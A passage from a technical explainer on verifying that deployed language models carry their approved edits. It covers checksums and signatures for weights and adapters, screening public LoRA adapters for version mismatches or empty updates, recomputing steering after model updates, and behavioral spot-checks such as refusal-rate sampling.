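An operator also has to confirm which version of a model a server is running. Operators usually do this with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the bits in a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the checksum is 256 bits long, and changing even one bit of the file produces a completely different checksum. If an inspector records the checksum of an approved model, the operator can later check that the server has an identical file.

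A checksum doesn't prove who made the file, because anyone who replaces the file can publish a new checksum with it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

How much these checks cover depends on where the change is stored.

| Placement | What the checksums or signatures must cover | What can still go wrong |
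|---|---|---|
| Weight matrices or bias terms, including a merged adapter | The model's files | The server compresses the weights as it loads them, or adds another adapter or offset |
| Separate adapter | The model's files, the adapter and its configuration | The server skips the adapter for some requests or applies a different one |
| Activation offset | The model's files, the vector, its settings and the code that adds it | A software update stops the code from running or makes it act at another layer |

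In every case, the operator also has to confirm that the running program loaded the same files that were checked. For a separate adapter or an offset, the server should log which change it applied to each request and at what strength.

Files with different checksums can contain the same edit. If two developers merge the same adapter using programs that round slightly differently, their files can have different checksums but behave almost identically.

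### Adapters that are empty or made for another model

A valid checksum is little help if the approved file was wrong to begin with. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found two such files among public adapters offered for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One, a 160 MB file, was advertised as improving programming, but its whole update had a size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of only 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for four working adapters. The other came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. Its configuration file correctly named Llama 3, but its public page described it as compatible with 3.1.

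Aharon and colleagues added each faulty adapter to a merge of the four working ones. The merged model solved 61.5% of the GSM8K math problems without the faulty adapters, 61.2% with the empty one and 38.1% with the one for Llama 3. They attribute the large drop to the mismatch between model versions. But this adapter's update had a size of 46, nearly three times the size of the largest working adapter's, and it might have done similar damage on Llama 3 itself, which none of the merges in the test used.

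*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) recommends two checks before using an adapter. The model named in its configuration must match the model it will run on, and its update must have a size above 1. Only 6 of 80 adapters sampled from search results passed. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different model and 11 had almost no effect on the weights. An adapter made for another version may work well on that version, so these figures don't mean that most public adapters are faulty. The paper also notes that public adapters often have little documentation, and poor records make mismatches more likely.

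Both checks can reject good adapters. The Nemotron adapter described earlier had a size of only 0.12, yet merging it raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming agents, from 60.7 to 69.1. A minimum size chosen for 8-billion-parameter models may not suit others. Comparing names can also reject a good adapter, because the same model may appear online under several names.

Checksums identify the original model more reliably than names do. Aharon and colleagues published a checksum for each adapter and a checksum of the original model's configuration and first three weight files. An adapter's developer could include a checksum of the complete model in the adapter's configuration, so the serving software can block the adapter from loading on any other version.

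### When the original model is updated

A developer who releases a new version of a model has to decide what to do with edits made for the old one. An adapter may load without an error if the new model's matrices have the same dimensions, but its effect can change because the layers around it are different. An offset's effect can change after fine-tuning for the same reason.

Some changes do carry over. Blank and colleagues computed steering vectors on two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one for following instructions and one for reasoning. With its own vectors applied, each version got better at predicting text that the other had generated while steered. This suggests that closely related versions represent some traits similarly, but it doesn't establish that an old vector would have its full effect on a new version.

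Embedded steering has to be recalculated when the model is updated. Suppose an update C changes a matrix from W to W + C. The old edit subtracts ddᵀW, but removing the direction d from the new matrix requires subtracting ddᵀ(W + C). Reusing the old edit leaves ddᵀC in place, so the new matrix can still write along d.

Retraining isn't always necessary, but the developer needs to repeat the original tests on the new version before relying on an old adapter or offset.

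### Why behavioral tests are still needed

Merging an adapter can change a model's answers even when every file is correct. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 adapters trained to stop models from following misleading cues in a prompt. Only three adapters met the criteria for equivalence that the researchers had set before looking at the results, which required the two versions to agree on at least 99% of their answers to 3,406 prompts and to differ by no more than 2 percentage points on each of three overall rates.

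Most differences in the overall rates were small, but merging noticeably weakened one training method. In Gemma-2-2B, merging raised the rate of following cues by 3.3 points for the cue used in training and by 5.9 points for new cues.

The size of the change in the file does not reveal such losses. Sandha and colleagues trained a second Nemotron adapter on the same data, but without rounding the merged weights during training. Merging preserved about the same share of both updates, yet the second adapter lost most of its benefit. The first kept its benefit because the team had rounded the merged weights at every training step, so they were optimizing the model they would release. A developer should therefore test an edit in the form that users will receive.

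A short test can detect a missing edit. Aharon and colleagues ran models with and without each adapter on ten brief prompts. The empty adapter never changed the most likely next token, while the working ones changed it for 20% to 40% of the prompts. But the adapter made for Llama 3 also changed it for 20%, so this test could not distinguish it from a working one.

A better test uses prompts on which the approved edit has a known effect. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a set of harmful requests with a safety edit and 60% without it. An operator could send 20 of these requests and require at least 18 refusals. If the answers are independent, the unedited model would pass only about 0.4% of the time, and the edited model would fail about 7.5% of the time. The operator should therefore repeat a failed test with new requests before concluding that the edit is missing. Repeating the test after every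 software update would also detect an offset that the server has stopped applying.
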